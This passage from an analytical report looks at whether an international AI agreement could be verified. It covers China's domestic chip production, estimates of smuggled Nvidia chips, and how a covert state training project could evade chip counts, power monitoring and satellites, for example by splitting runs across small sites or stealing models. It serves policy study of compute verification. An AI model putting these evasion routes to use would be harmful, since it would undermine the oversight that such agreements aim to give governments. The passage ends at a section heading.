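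Seismologists could not say which of those chances was good enough. Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections or even five, while conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad system. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing anyway, to stay ahead in weapons technology. Khrushchev had his own reasons to refuse inspections, and later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". In July 1963 he withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The treaty signed that August left underground tests legal and needed no inspectors, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

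Two decades later the Reagan administration announced that a complete test ban was not a priority even if the United States could verify it, so verification had evidently never been the main objection for some opponents.

The same argument would arise over AI. American negotiators have traditionally used the Baker–Nitze test. As New Paradigms Forum describes it, the test requires them to detect militarily significant cheating in time to respond. What counts as significant depends on the agreement, since Plan A could survive hidden clusters that would undermine MIRI's proposed halt. Improvements in training methods would sometimes make either agreement's limits out of date, and opponents could cite every improvement as proof that this had happened.

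Daley proposes that the United States and China test monitoring equipment together before their positions harden. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged technical data only after they had begun arguing over the number of inspections. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on that January's private talks records that Soviet diplomats handed over a list of 73 seismic stations and that both sides supplied data on background noise. The Soviet side ended the talks within three weeks.

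In a later, more successful effort, an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The system's network has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 despite this work, so joint testing can't create the political will for an agreement, but it can make exaggerated doubts harder to sustain. For AI, Daley proposes short rounds of tests, perhaps unofficial at first, in which laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists would measure what a system detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

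The dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections had nothing to do with supply chains, and an AI treaty could fail in the same way even if every chip came from Taiwan. But a second supply chain would give opponents a stronger argument. In the earlier example of an invented country, the possible error in the chip count roughly quadrupled when most of the chips were made at home, and a senator who wanted to defeat a treaty could cite an error of that size without exaggerating.

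## How soon China could make AI chips without foreign suppliers

The error in a foreign count of China's AI chips depends on how many China makes at home. It already makes some that leave little trace in foreign suppliers' records. Huawei began mass production of its Ascend 950PR early in 2026. Epoch AI expects most of the processors to come from SMIC and thinks the memory could come from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of computer memory. But SMIC and CXMT depend heavily on foreign machines. Replacing all of these machines will probably take China until well into the 2030s, but within two or three years it could produce enough chips to make a foreign count unreliable.

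### Lithography

China is furthest behind in lithography, the step that prints a chip's pattern on the wafer. In December 2025, Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV lithography machine that was still years from production. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China is developing the technology, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

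That month, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) described an EUV light source from Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up. The company says 90 percent of the components are Chinese and promises a commercial version in three to five years. The source produced 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, while ASML's production machines use several hundred. With so little light, a machine would take far too long to process each wafer. The experts Jo consulted doubt that China can build a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless.

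ASML took about 13 years to go from its first EUV prototypes in 2006 to high-volume production in 2019. At the same pace, China would reach high-volume production in late 2038, or in mid-2032 at twice the pace. Chinese engineers already know that the method works, but they lack ASML's suppliers.

China has made more concrete progress with immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns than older DUV machines by shining light through a layer of water. Potkin reports in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* that Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, has begun making them. It reportedly plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML makes 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

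The Chinese machine still needs testing, and All About Industries' *China plans delivery of five own DUV lithography machines this year* compares it to a model that ASML introduced in 2008. Its designers intended it for 28-nanometre chips, a generation from the early 2010s. Tom's Hardware's *China's largest chipmaker testing first homegrown immersion DUV litho tool* says a fab could also use it for 7-nanometre chips by exposing each layer several times, which is slower and spoils more chips. The machine may also rely on foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the leading Chinese machine uses lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML. If so, the number of machines China can build depends on how many of these lenses it can get, until it learns to make its own.

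Forecasts of Chinese failure deserve some caution too. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, an Institute for Progress study (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, October 2025), cited an analyst who thought China unlikely to gain meaningful capability in immersion DUV within ten years. Aishengna was making machines nine months later. The analyst may still be right about machines good enough for AI chips, since ASML took about 15 years to get from its first immersion machine to one that could make 7-nanometre chips.

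Chinese fabs have a large stock of ASML machines. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a report that some fabs have used second-hand parts and outside engineers to upgrade older machines enough to keep making 7-nanometre chips. If foreign suppliers cut off all parts and servicing, Chinese production would probably decline over several years as machines wore out.

### Other tools and design software

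Foreign companies still sell about three quarters of the chipmaking equipment that Chinese fabs buy, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. But the five largest foreign suppliers' sales in China have shrunk by about 3 percent a year since mid-2024, while sales by the five largest Chinese suppliers have grown by 36 percent a year. If the whole market followed those rates, Chinese suppliers would have half of it in a little over three years and 90 percent in about ten.

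The most successful Chinese toolmaker, Naura, sells nearly every kind of chipmaking machine except lithography machines. At the end of 2025 it overtook Tokyo Electron and the American company KLA to become the third-largest supplier of such tools in China. An article in American Affairs predicts that Chinese tools will have a dramatic effect on the world's IT industry by 2030. Sales figures aren't enough to determine how soon China could do without foreign suppliers, because a fab needs every tool in the sequence and China may replace the hardest ones last.

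Chinese chip designers also depend on American and German design software, although the Chinese government supports domestic alternatives from Empyrean and Primarius. Software is probably a weaker constraint than machinery, because a designer who loses access to updates may be able to keep using an old version, which doesn't wear out.

### Making the processors

SMIC's best process packs 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. Epoch AI puts this at about half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips, and expects SMIC to remain about that far behind through 2030. SMIC is still improving. In December 2025 the research firm TechInsights examined a new Huawei phone processor and called it the most advanced chip yet made in China, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025).

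Phone processors are small, which makes them much easier to produce than AI chips. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one:

**share of good dies = e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)**

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has two logic dies of about 6.65 square centimetres each. If 20 percent of these dies worked, the wafer would have 0.24 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect rate, 38 percent of the Ascend 950's dies would work, because its two dies are only about 4 square centimetres each. Huawei probably chose the smaller size for this reason, although it makes the chip somewhat slower. Adamson and colleagues cite estimates from 2025 that only 5 to 20 percent of Huawei's AI chips worked, compared with 60 to 80 percent of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

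SMIC may have enough capacity for AI chips even with poor yields. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively puts its advanced production at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. By its estimate, 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month. The 98 percent utilisation that Kok and colleagues reported for SMIC probably includes its older kinds of chip. The Chinese government could also give AI chips priority over phone chips.

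### Memory and packaging

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) currently limits Huawei's production more than processors do. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, shortly before the American ban, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. After that, they will depend on smuggling and on CXMT. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the number of wafers it uses for HBM each month from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

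CXMT has a good record in ordinary memory. Its products there are two or three years behind the best, and its share of world capacity has grown from 10 to over 16 percent since 2024. HBM is harder to make because it requires stacking thin memory dies and connecting them vertically. In the summer of 2026, Rhodium Group still described CXMT's plan to mass-produce HBM3, the generation used in the original H100, as unproven.

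Adamson and colleagues estimated that Chinese HBM would be enough for 275,000 Ascend chips in 2026, and Epoch AI later estimated about 240,000. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both estimates rely on SemiAnalysis's projections for CXMT, and an error in those projections would skew both in the same direction.

Packaging is China's smallest obstacle. Companies such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades. Chinese companies still import many of the best bonding machines, which join dies together, but export controls do not cover most of them. Huawei plans to use such machines to stack logic dies to make up for the low transistor density of SMIC's chips, although its roadmap puts the first stacked Ascend in 2030. Stacking multiplies the losses from defects. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of the small phone dies made with a process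 worked, 12 percent of the largest AI dies made with it would work, and about 1 percent of two-layer stacks of those AI dies.

### Chinese designs with foreign parts

Some of Huawei's AI chips have relied on foreign suppliers. In October 2024, researchers found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, although the United States had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company, had ordered nearly 3 million of the dies as its own products and passed them to Huawei. A later examination of the Ascend 910C also found TSMC dies, along with memory from Samsung and SK hynix. In October 2025, Adamson and colleagues still considered it possible that China had never mass-produced Huawei's AI chips.

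Moving to SMIC seems to have set Huawei back. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the chip Huawei planned for 2026 was less powerful than the one it was already selling.

The Sophgo case also shows a weakness in counting chips at TSMC. Sophgo bought wafers instead of finished chips, so inspectors who watched only TSMC's packaging lines would probably have missed all 3 million dies. The fab's records included the dies, but under the wrong customer's name.

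In 2026 foreign parts are still important. Epoch AI divides its estimate of 1.5 million Huawei AI chips by the source of their memory.

| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

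About a third of the chips therefore contain foreign memory. The other 990,000 may be wholly Chinese apart from the machines used to make them. An Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100, so these 990,000 chips amount to roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents.

### Estimates of output

Adamson and colleagues measure output in B300-equivalents, after a newer Nvidia chip that is about 3.8 times as fast as an H100. They estimate Huawei's 2026 production at 62,000 to 160,000 and American companies' at 6.89 million. The Huawei figures come from a SemiAnalysis forecast and a Bloomberg report, which they converted using each chip's total processing performance (TPP). For the American figure, they started from Nvidia's revenue and prices, projected its growth, and scaled up the result using Nvidia's share of TSMC's packaging capacity.

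Later and more generous estimates are higher. The table's H100-equivalents for CFR and Rhodium Group are calculated as if each chip were as fast as an Ascend 950.

| Estimate | Huawei's output | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adamson and colleagues, 2026 | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents | 235,000 to 610,000 | Outside forecasts of chip numbers |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million chips | 880,000 | Memory available from each source |
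| CFR, 2026 | 2 million chips | About 1 million | Deliberately high assumption |
| Rhodium Group, 2027 | 1.2 million to over 6 million chips | 600,000 to over 3 million | SMIC's capacity and yield, ignoring memory |

Epoch AI's figure is higher than that of Adamson and colleagues largely because Huawei found a way around the HBM shortage. Huawei put slower memory in half of its chips, the 950PR, and sold them for the part of running a model that depends less on memory speed. Such redesigns can quickly make a forecast based on one bottleneck outdated. Without the 950PR, Epoch AI's estimate would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents, well inside the earlier range.

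Chinese companies besides Huawei also produce AI chips. Cambricon aimed to deliver 500,000 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, though it competes with Huawei for the same wafers and memory. Adamson and colleagues assume that the other Chinese designers together add half as much computing power as Huawei.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei's output could reach 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030.

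### Training large models on Chinese chips

Programming software used to be a good reason to doubt that Chinese chips could train large models at all. CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, is much less mature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

Other companies have since succeeded in training models on Chinese chips. The South Korean news site iNews24, citing Global Times, reports that the delivery company Meituan finished training LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. China Telecom trained Xing 4.1, a model with 285 billion parameters, on 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910C chips with Huawei's MindSpore software. Adapting the model to the chip made training 15 to 30 percent faster. ByteDance has also completed the main stage of training its Seed-OSS model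 on Chinese chips. A Beijing institute has developed software called FlagOS, which supports 35 chips from 21 manufacturers and is meant to make it easier to switch between them.

These reports are good evidence that large training runs no longer require Nvidia, but they do little to show that China can make the chips independently, since investigators found TSMC dies and Korean memory in the 910C. They also omit how many attempts failed, how long the runs took and how much of the chips' rated speed the developers achieved. Global Times has an obvious interest in reporting successes. By contrast, the founder of the start-up MiniMax called the shortage of computing power the biggest constraint on his new M4 model and gave the model 50 points out of 100.

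Still, a 910C's rated speed is about 0.8 times that of an H100, so China Telecom's cluster is equivalent to about 6,500 H100s. That is already large enough that Baker and colleagues would want inspectors to be able to find it.

### Parity and a covert programme

The middle of the range that Adamson and colleagues give for Huawei's output in 2026 is about 110,000 B300-equivalents. If output starts there and doubles every year, it will reach 880,000 in 2029 and pass the American output of 2026 only in 2032. American output is growing too. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's to increase from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, which is also about a doubling each year, so Huawei would not catch up at these rates.

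A covert programme needs far less than parity. For example, the Chinese government could secretly set aside 5 percent of Huawei's output from 2027 to 2029 by slightly understating the yield. If 40 percent of the dies worked and the factory declared 38 percent, one good die in 20 would go unreported.

| Yearly growth | Output in 2029 (B300-equivalents) | First year above the American output of 2026 | Hidden by the end of 2029 (H100-equivalents) |
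|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110,000 | Never | 63,000 |
| 50 percent | 370,000 | 2037 | 150,000 |
| Doubling | 880,000 | 2032 | 290,000 |
| Tripling | 2,970,000 | 2030 | 810,000 |

Epoch AI's forecast for chips with Chinese HBM alone implies that output will nearly triple each year between 2026 and 2028, from a very low base. If the true starting figure is twice as high, as Epoch AI's higher estimate suggests, China would reach every output level in the row for doubling a year earlier.

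The growth rate greatly affects the date of parity, which ranges from 2030 to never, but it has much less effect on when a count of foreign-made chips stops being sufficient. Even with no growth, 5 percent of one year's output is about 21,000 H100-equivalents, four times the roughly 5,000 that Baker and colleagues' scheme would aim to detect. Under a treaty with a threshold of 100,000, the count would be sufficient until about 2029 if Huawei's output grew by 50 percent a year. Inspectors would therefore need access to SMIC and CXMT from the first day of Plan A's registry, which would start in 2028 or 2029.

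Diverting chips would leave fewer for companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, but a government that thought a secret AI project was vital would probably accept a 5 percent loss.

### Whether AI could speed this up

Forecasts based on factory plans, like Epoch AI's, make little allowance for AI speeding up the engineering. AI would probably help soonest with software. Rewriting CUDA programs for Huawei's chips is laborious, but a computer can test the result within minutes, so an AI coding agent can try many versions. AI could also help Chinese companies improve their chip design software and lay out designs that suit SMIC's process.

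Chip manufacturing gives engineers slow feedback. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Engineers can take some measurements along the way, and AI may help them choose better experiments, but they still have to wait for the wafers to be processed. They also have to run thousands of wafers through a new lithography machine to show that it is reliable.

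If AI shortened the doubling time from twelve months to nine, Huawei's output would reach 880,000 B300-equivalents only nine months earlier. AI could save much more time on EUV, which might otherwise take more than a decade to develop. American and Dutch engineers will also use AI, which may keep them ahead. Their lead would not preserve the chip count, though, because that depends on how many chips China makes.

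## How many AI chips could escape a count, and what they could train

The number of AI chips smuggled into China despite American export controls gives some idea of how many could be missing from a future registry. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power at the time, or roughly as much as Elon Musk's company xAI had.

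### Estimating the smuggled stock

Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it added up the chips reported missing or diverted in indictments and press reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nine tenths of these. In the first, prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, diverted servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The second case, involving Megaspeed in Singapore, accounts for another 111,000.

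Some allegations may be false, and some diverted chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment, for example, explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth of servers arrived there. But journalists and police also miss a lot of smuggling. Epoch AI therefore reduces the alleged total to allow for errors, then divides it by the share of smuggling that it thinks they uncover.

A rough version of the calculation starts with three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the chips in the smaller cases, which come to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. If the reports are 80 percent accurate, about 150,000 remain. If those are a quarter of all smuggled chips, the total is about 610,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000.

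The estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that is detected, which is largely a guess. Epoch AI puts that share at about 25 percent but allows for anything from 10 percent, which would make the rough total 1.5 million chips, to 80 percent, which would make it 190,000. It based the guess partly on studies suggesting that investigators detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud.

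At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For example, 75 sellers with sales of 1,600 chips each a year would sell 120,000 a year. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so sellers look for customers fairly openly, and American reporters found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. After adding chips that buyers obtained outside this market, Epoch AI reached a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

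The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Sellers' advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS considered those listings patchy and probably unreliable. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated the total smuggled through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents.

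The three estimates are fairly close, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS model of the market. Epoch's final range may also be too narrow. Averaging the two simulations produced a smaller range than either had alone. That makes sense only if their errors are unrelated, but some of the same chips probably appear in both.

The 660,000 chips are also a poor estimate of how many would escape a count that China agreed to. Their owners hid them from the US government but had less reason to hide them from their own. Many are probably in ordinary data centres, where an inspector with permission to enter could count them. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports that some owners left records of their purchases. However, if the Chinese government left all the smuggled chips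 out of its declaration, the count would miss about 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

### The Megaspeed case

Even one company's chips can be hard to count. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's list includes the other 50,000, though Epoch AI acknowledges that none of them may have gone to China.

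Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers. According to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), the company said that six months of on-site inspections and reviews by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of violations. Nvidia has also said that investigators "debunked" the claims in 2025.

The US investigation of Megaspeed remains open. In a joint statement reported in The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), the Commerce and Justice departments said Commerce began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, federal agents visited Megaspeed in Singapore, and Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

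The case became a public scandal in November 2026, when Jensen Huang stepped down as head of Nvidia after acknowledging an extramarital affair, reportedly with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. According to China Money Network, the New York Times had reported that American intelligence agencies believed she was passing information to Beijing. China's embassy called the allegations groundless smears, and Nvidia said it had no reason to think that its secrets or national security had been compromised.

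On 8 December, prosecutors charged a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao, with conspiring to break the export controls. They allege that he financed purchases of Nvidia servers for Megaspeed and helped coordinate their shipment to China (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law.

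The new charges could lower the smuggling estimate. They extend the Supermicro case, which the Justice Department announced in March in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Epoch AI had treated Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases, so it may have counted some servers twice. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were also counted among Supermicro's, the rough total calculated above would fall from 610,000 to about 430,000.

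Megaspeed kept its chips in countries that let American officials in, and Nvidia had sold it much of the hardware. Yet two years after the investigation began, Megaspeed and the US government still disagree about whether any chips were diverted. An international inspectorate would have to settle many such cases, often with less cooperation.

### From hidden chips to training runs

What a hidden stock could train depends on how long it runs and how efficiently. At the 40 percent of rated speed assumed earlier, an H100 contributes about 6.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in 180 days:

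**chips needed = size of the training run ÷ (6.2 × 10²¹)**

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore needs about 16,000 H100s, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 160. The table assumes that all the chips work together on one run.

| Hidden H100s | FLOP in 180 days | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 10²⁴ | 50 years | 6 months |
| 5,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 19 months | 6 days |
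| 16,000 | 10²⁶ | 6 months | 2 days |
| 100,000 | 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 660,000 | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 4 days | 1 hour |

If training a leading model took 10²⁶ FLOP, 16,000 H100s could do it in six months. Those chips would be about 2.4 percent of the median estimate of smuggled chips and 5.5 percent of the low estimate.

But a developer that owned only those 16,000 chips would probably need much longer to produce the model. Developers run many experiments before they know what to train, and some large runs fail. They also need chips to use the model afterwards. Smuggled chips belong to many owners, so a government would first have to gather enough of them in one project. If poor networking halved efficiency to 20 percent, the same run would need 32,000 chips.

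The limit in MIRI's draft treaty is a hundred times lower, at 10²⁴ FLOP. The 160 H100s that could reach it are about one four-thousandth of the median smuggled stock, and no plausible search would find every group of that size. With today's methods, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be much weaker than the best current models. The treaty would also restrict research because of the danger that someone finds better methods. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, so inspectors might be able to track these people more easily than the last few hundred chips.

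### Finding a hidden data centre

A large AI data centre is hard to hide mainly because it uses so much electricity. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, enough for 5,500 American homes. At the same rate, 16,000 would need about 19 megawatts, 100,000 would need 120, and 660,000 would need nearly 800, which is close to the output of a large nuclear reactor.

A 6-megawatt site would not stand out. The world already had about 500 data centres with a capacity above 10 megawatts in 2023, and more than 80 percent of data centre power went to work other than AI. An unexplained 6-megawatt load would most likely belong to a business such as a bank or a video service.

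Power use will also become less informative as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work a chip does per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. After four years at that rate, 5,000 H100-equivalents would need less than 1 megawatt, and 100,000 would need about 18 megawatts. But a hidden project would benefit only if it had the newer chips, and a registry started by then would make those harder to divert.

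Satellites work best on the largest sites. They can show a building, its power connection and its cooling equipment, but capacity estimates based on that cooling equipment can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Researchers who use public sources are also more likely to miss sites below 100 megawatts, such as a cluster of 80,000 H100 chips.

Public sources miss most AI chips even when nobody is trying to hide them. Epoch AI's *Coverage* estimates that its database of chip clusters included only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power in early 2025. The database included 43 percent of Meta's computing power but only about 2 percent of the chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Intelligence agencies presumably know more, because they can use better satellites, intercepted messages and informants. But they would still have to identify the hidden sites among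 many legitimate ones that outsiders have never mapped.

A country can also detect large purchases through customs data and financial intelligence, which *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists among the methods it can use without the other side's permission. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion, 16,000 about $500 million and 160 about $5 million. A foreign agency has a reasonable chance of noticing a $3 billion purchase that crosses borders, but much less chance if a Chinese ministry buys Chinese chips with money that never leaves the country.

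All these methods are much more likely to detect a large secret project than a small one. A project with several hundred thousand chips in one place would need its own large power supply, billions of dollars and a large staff. Satellites and power data would probably not reveal a project with 5,000 chips, so the other government would have to rely on informants or a discrepancy in the chip count.

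### Training across several sites

A developer could also divide 100,000 chips among 20 sites, as Scher and Thiergart fear. The project would still need 120 megawatts, but no single site would use more than 6.

Companies have already trained leading models across more than one data centre. Google used several for Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, and connected them through its own network. Outsiders estimate that it used 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 chips, or roughly 50,000 to 80,000 in total. A government with its own fibre-optic cables could probably do the same.

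Sites also need to exchange less data than they used to. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind method that cuts the bandwidth needed for distributed training by a factor of 100. For a model with 70 billion parameters, traffic would fall from about 1.1 trillion bits a second to 11 billion, about a tenth of what a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries.

Splitting a training run among several sites makes it less efficient, but probably not enough to deter a government. Scher and Thiergart suppose that using 20 sites would make a run 30 percent more expensive, which a state could easily afford. With that loss of efficiency, 100,000 H100s would take 38 days instead of 29 to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

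Distributed training also weakens limits on small clusters. MIRI's draft treaty would leave 16-chip clusters unmonitored. If ten of them, with 160 chips in total, trained a model together without losing much efficiency, they could reach the treaty's 10²⁴ limit in six months, though each would be legal on its own. Inspectors would have to find out whether the clusters were cooperating, and they could not do that by counting chips.

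Using more sites also gives the other side more chances to find one. If each of the 20 sites independently had a 5 percent chance of being found in a given year, the other side would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰), and evidence from that site might lead to the rest. A single site with 100,000 chips would be safer for the project only if its chance of being found were below 64 percent. If each small site had only a 1 percent chance of being found, the total chance would fall to 18 percent, so the advantage of dividing the work depends on how hard the small sites are to find.

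### How much computing power a hidden project could have

Plan A contains the most detailed published estimates of what a secret project could achieve under an agreement. It assumes most chips would be easy to find. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, say about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. The remaining 1 percent would have been about 200,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

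The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort that began diverting chips a year before the agreement could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80 percent range, and it assumes that the American government carries out the plan competently. A reader quotes this as the supplement's main estimate in the comments on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026).

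The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later. That is about 0.75 percent of the roughly 200 million H100-equivalents that the world has at the start of 2029 in the scenario. The scenario's own covert project is smaller, with about 500,000.

The smuggling record suggests that these percentages could be too low. The median estimate of smuggled chips is 3 percent of the world's stock, more than twice the top of the range. Inspectors under an agreement would have access to customer records and Chinese data centres, so they should find many chips that American officials cannot trace today. But Plan A assumes the US government enforces its rules well, and the Megaspeed investigation has been slow.

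The AI Futures Project thinks the other side would very likely discover a project of this size, but it is less sure of that than of the project's slow progress. It says its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. It hopes future technology will help, especially reliable lie detectors and AI audits that protect the inspected side's secrets.

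### How fast a hidden project could advance

The argument that a hidden project would be slow depends on how much AI research needs computing power. Researchers need chips to test ideas, and once AI systems do most of the research, running those systems takes chips too. The AI Futures Project estimates that with a tenth of the computing power, the rapid improvement of AI by AI would be about six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8 times.

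If the same relation holds for larger gaps, it gives a simple formula, because 10 to the power of 0.78 is about 6:

**slowdown = (lawful research compute ÷ hidden compute)^0.78**

In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for lawful AI research. The table below gives the formula's results for several hidden stocks, with the results for slowdowns of 3.5 and 8 in brackets.

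| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of the world's total | Years needed to match one year of lawful research at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.25 percent | 62 (18 to 120) |
| 1.5 million | 0.75 percent | 26 (10 to 44) |
| 3 million | 1.5 percent | 15 (7 to 24) |
| 10 million | 5 percent | 6 (3.5 to 8) |

Plan A claims, as reported by Astral Codex Ten, that a project using a hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to build a dangerous system. This fits the third row if developers were about a year from such a system when the agreement began. If they were three months away, the same project would need about four years. The formula is least reliable for the smallest stocks, since nobody has tested whether the relation holds when one side has 200 times as much computing power as the other.

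A slow project also has to stay hidden for longer. If the other side has a 20 percent chance of discovering it each year, the chance of discovery is 67 percent within five years and 89 percent within ten. The chips would wear out during that time, and replacing them would create new risks of discovery.

Still, 1.5 million H100-equivalents is more than twice the computing power xAI had at the end of 2025. A project of that size would be slow compared with the lawful developers of 2029, but it could probably do research at least as fast as a leading company did a few years earlier. If a treaty stopped everyone else, the project could eventually overtake them just by continuing.

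One reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that a human brain may need only about 10¹⁵ operations a second. An H100 performs about that many, so the hidden chips would have the raw computing power of more than a million brains. Nobody knows how to write a program as efficient as a brain, and estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely. Still, if algorithms became efficient enough, the limited number of chips would stop being an obstacle.

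Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. If the threefold yearly progress mentioned earlier continued for three years, a developer could match the results of today's 10²⁶ FLOP run in 180 days with about 590 H100s instead of 16,000. With sixfold yearly progress, it would need 74. AI systems that help with research could speed up this progress further.

A hidden project would gain from this progress only if it learned about the new methods or discovered them itself. Plan A would make lawful research public, so the hidden project could copy it. To reduce this risk, the plan would slow work on algorithms and let lawful developers improve their models mainly by using more chips. The AI Futures Project also wants to encourage methods that work only at very large scale, because a small hidden project couldn't use them.

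The hidden project might also steal a finished model. The AI Futures Project does not know whether governments could tell early on that they had made such theft impossible, or how much a hidden project could learn by training on the answers of lawful models. With a stolen model, the hidden project could skip the original training run and start using the model for research immediately. It would start level with the lawful developers but then fall behind because it would have fewer chips to run the model on.

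The extra chips that keep lawful developers far ahead under Plan A are also a risk. The AI researcher Tom Davidson calls them "dry tinder", because companies or governments could quickly turn them to unrestricted research if the agreement collapsed. The AI Futures Project has suggested studying a version of the plan that limits chips more strictly than algorithms, which it thinks would be easier to enforce. But cutting lawful developers' research chips from 100 million H100-equivalents to 10 million would let a hidden project with 1.5 million match one year of their work in a little over four years, instead of 26.

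## Whether each side could trust chips and monitors made by the other

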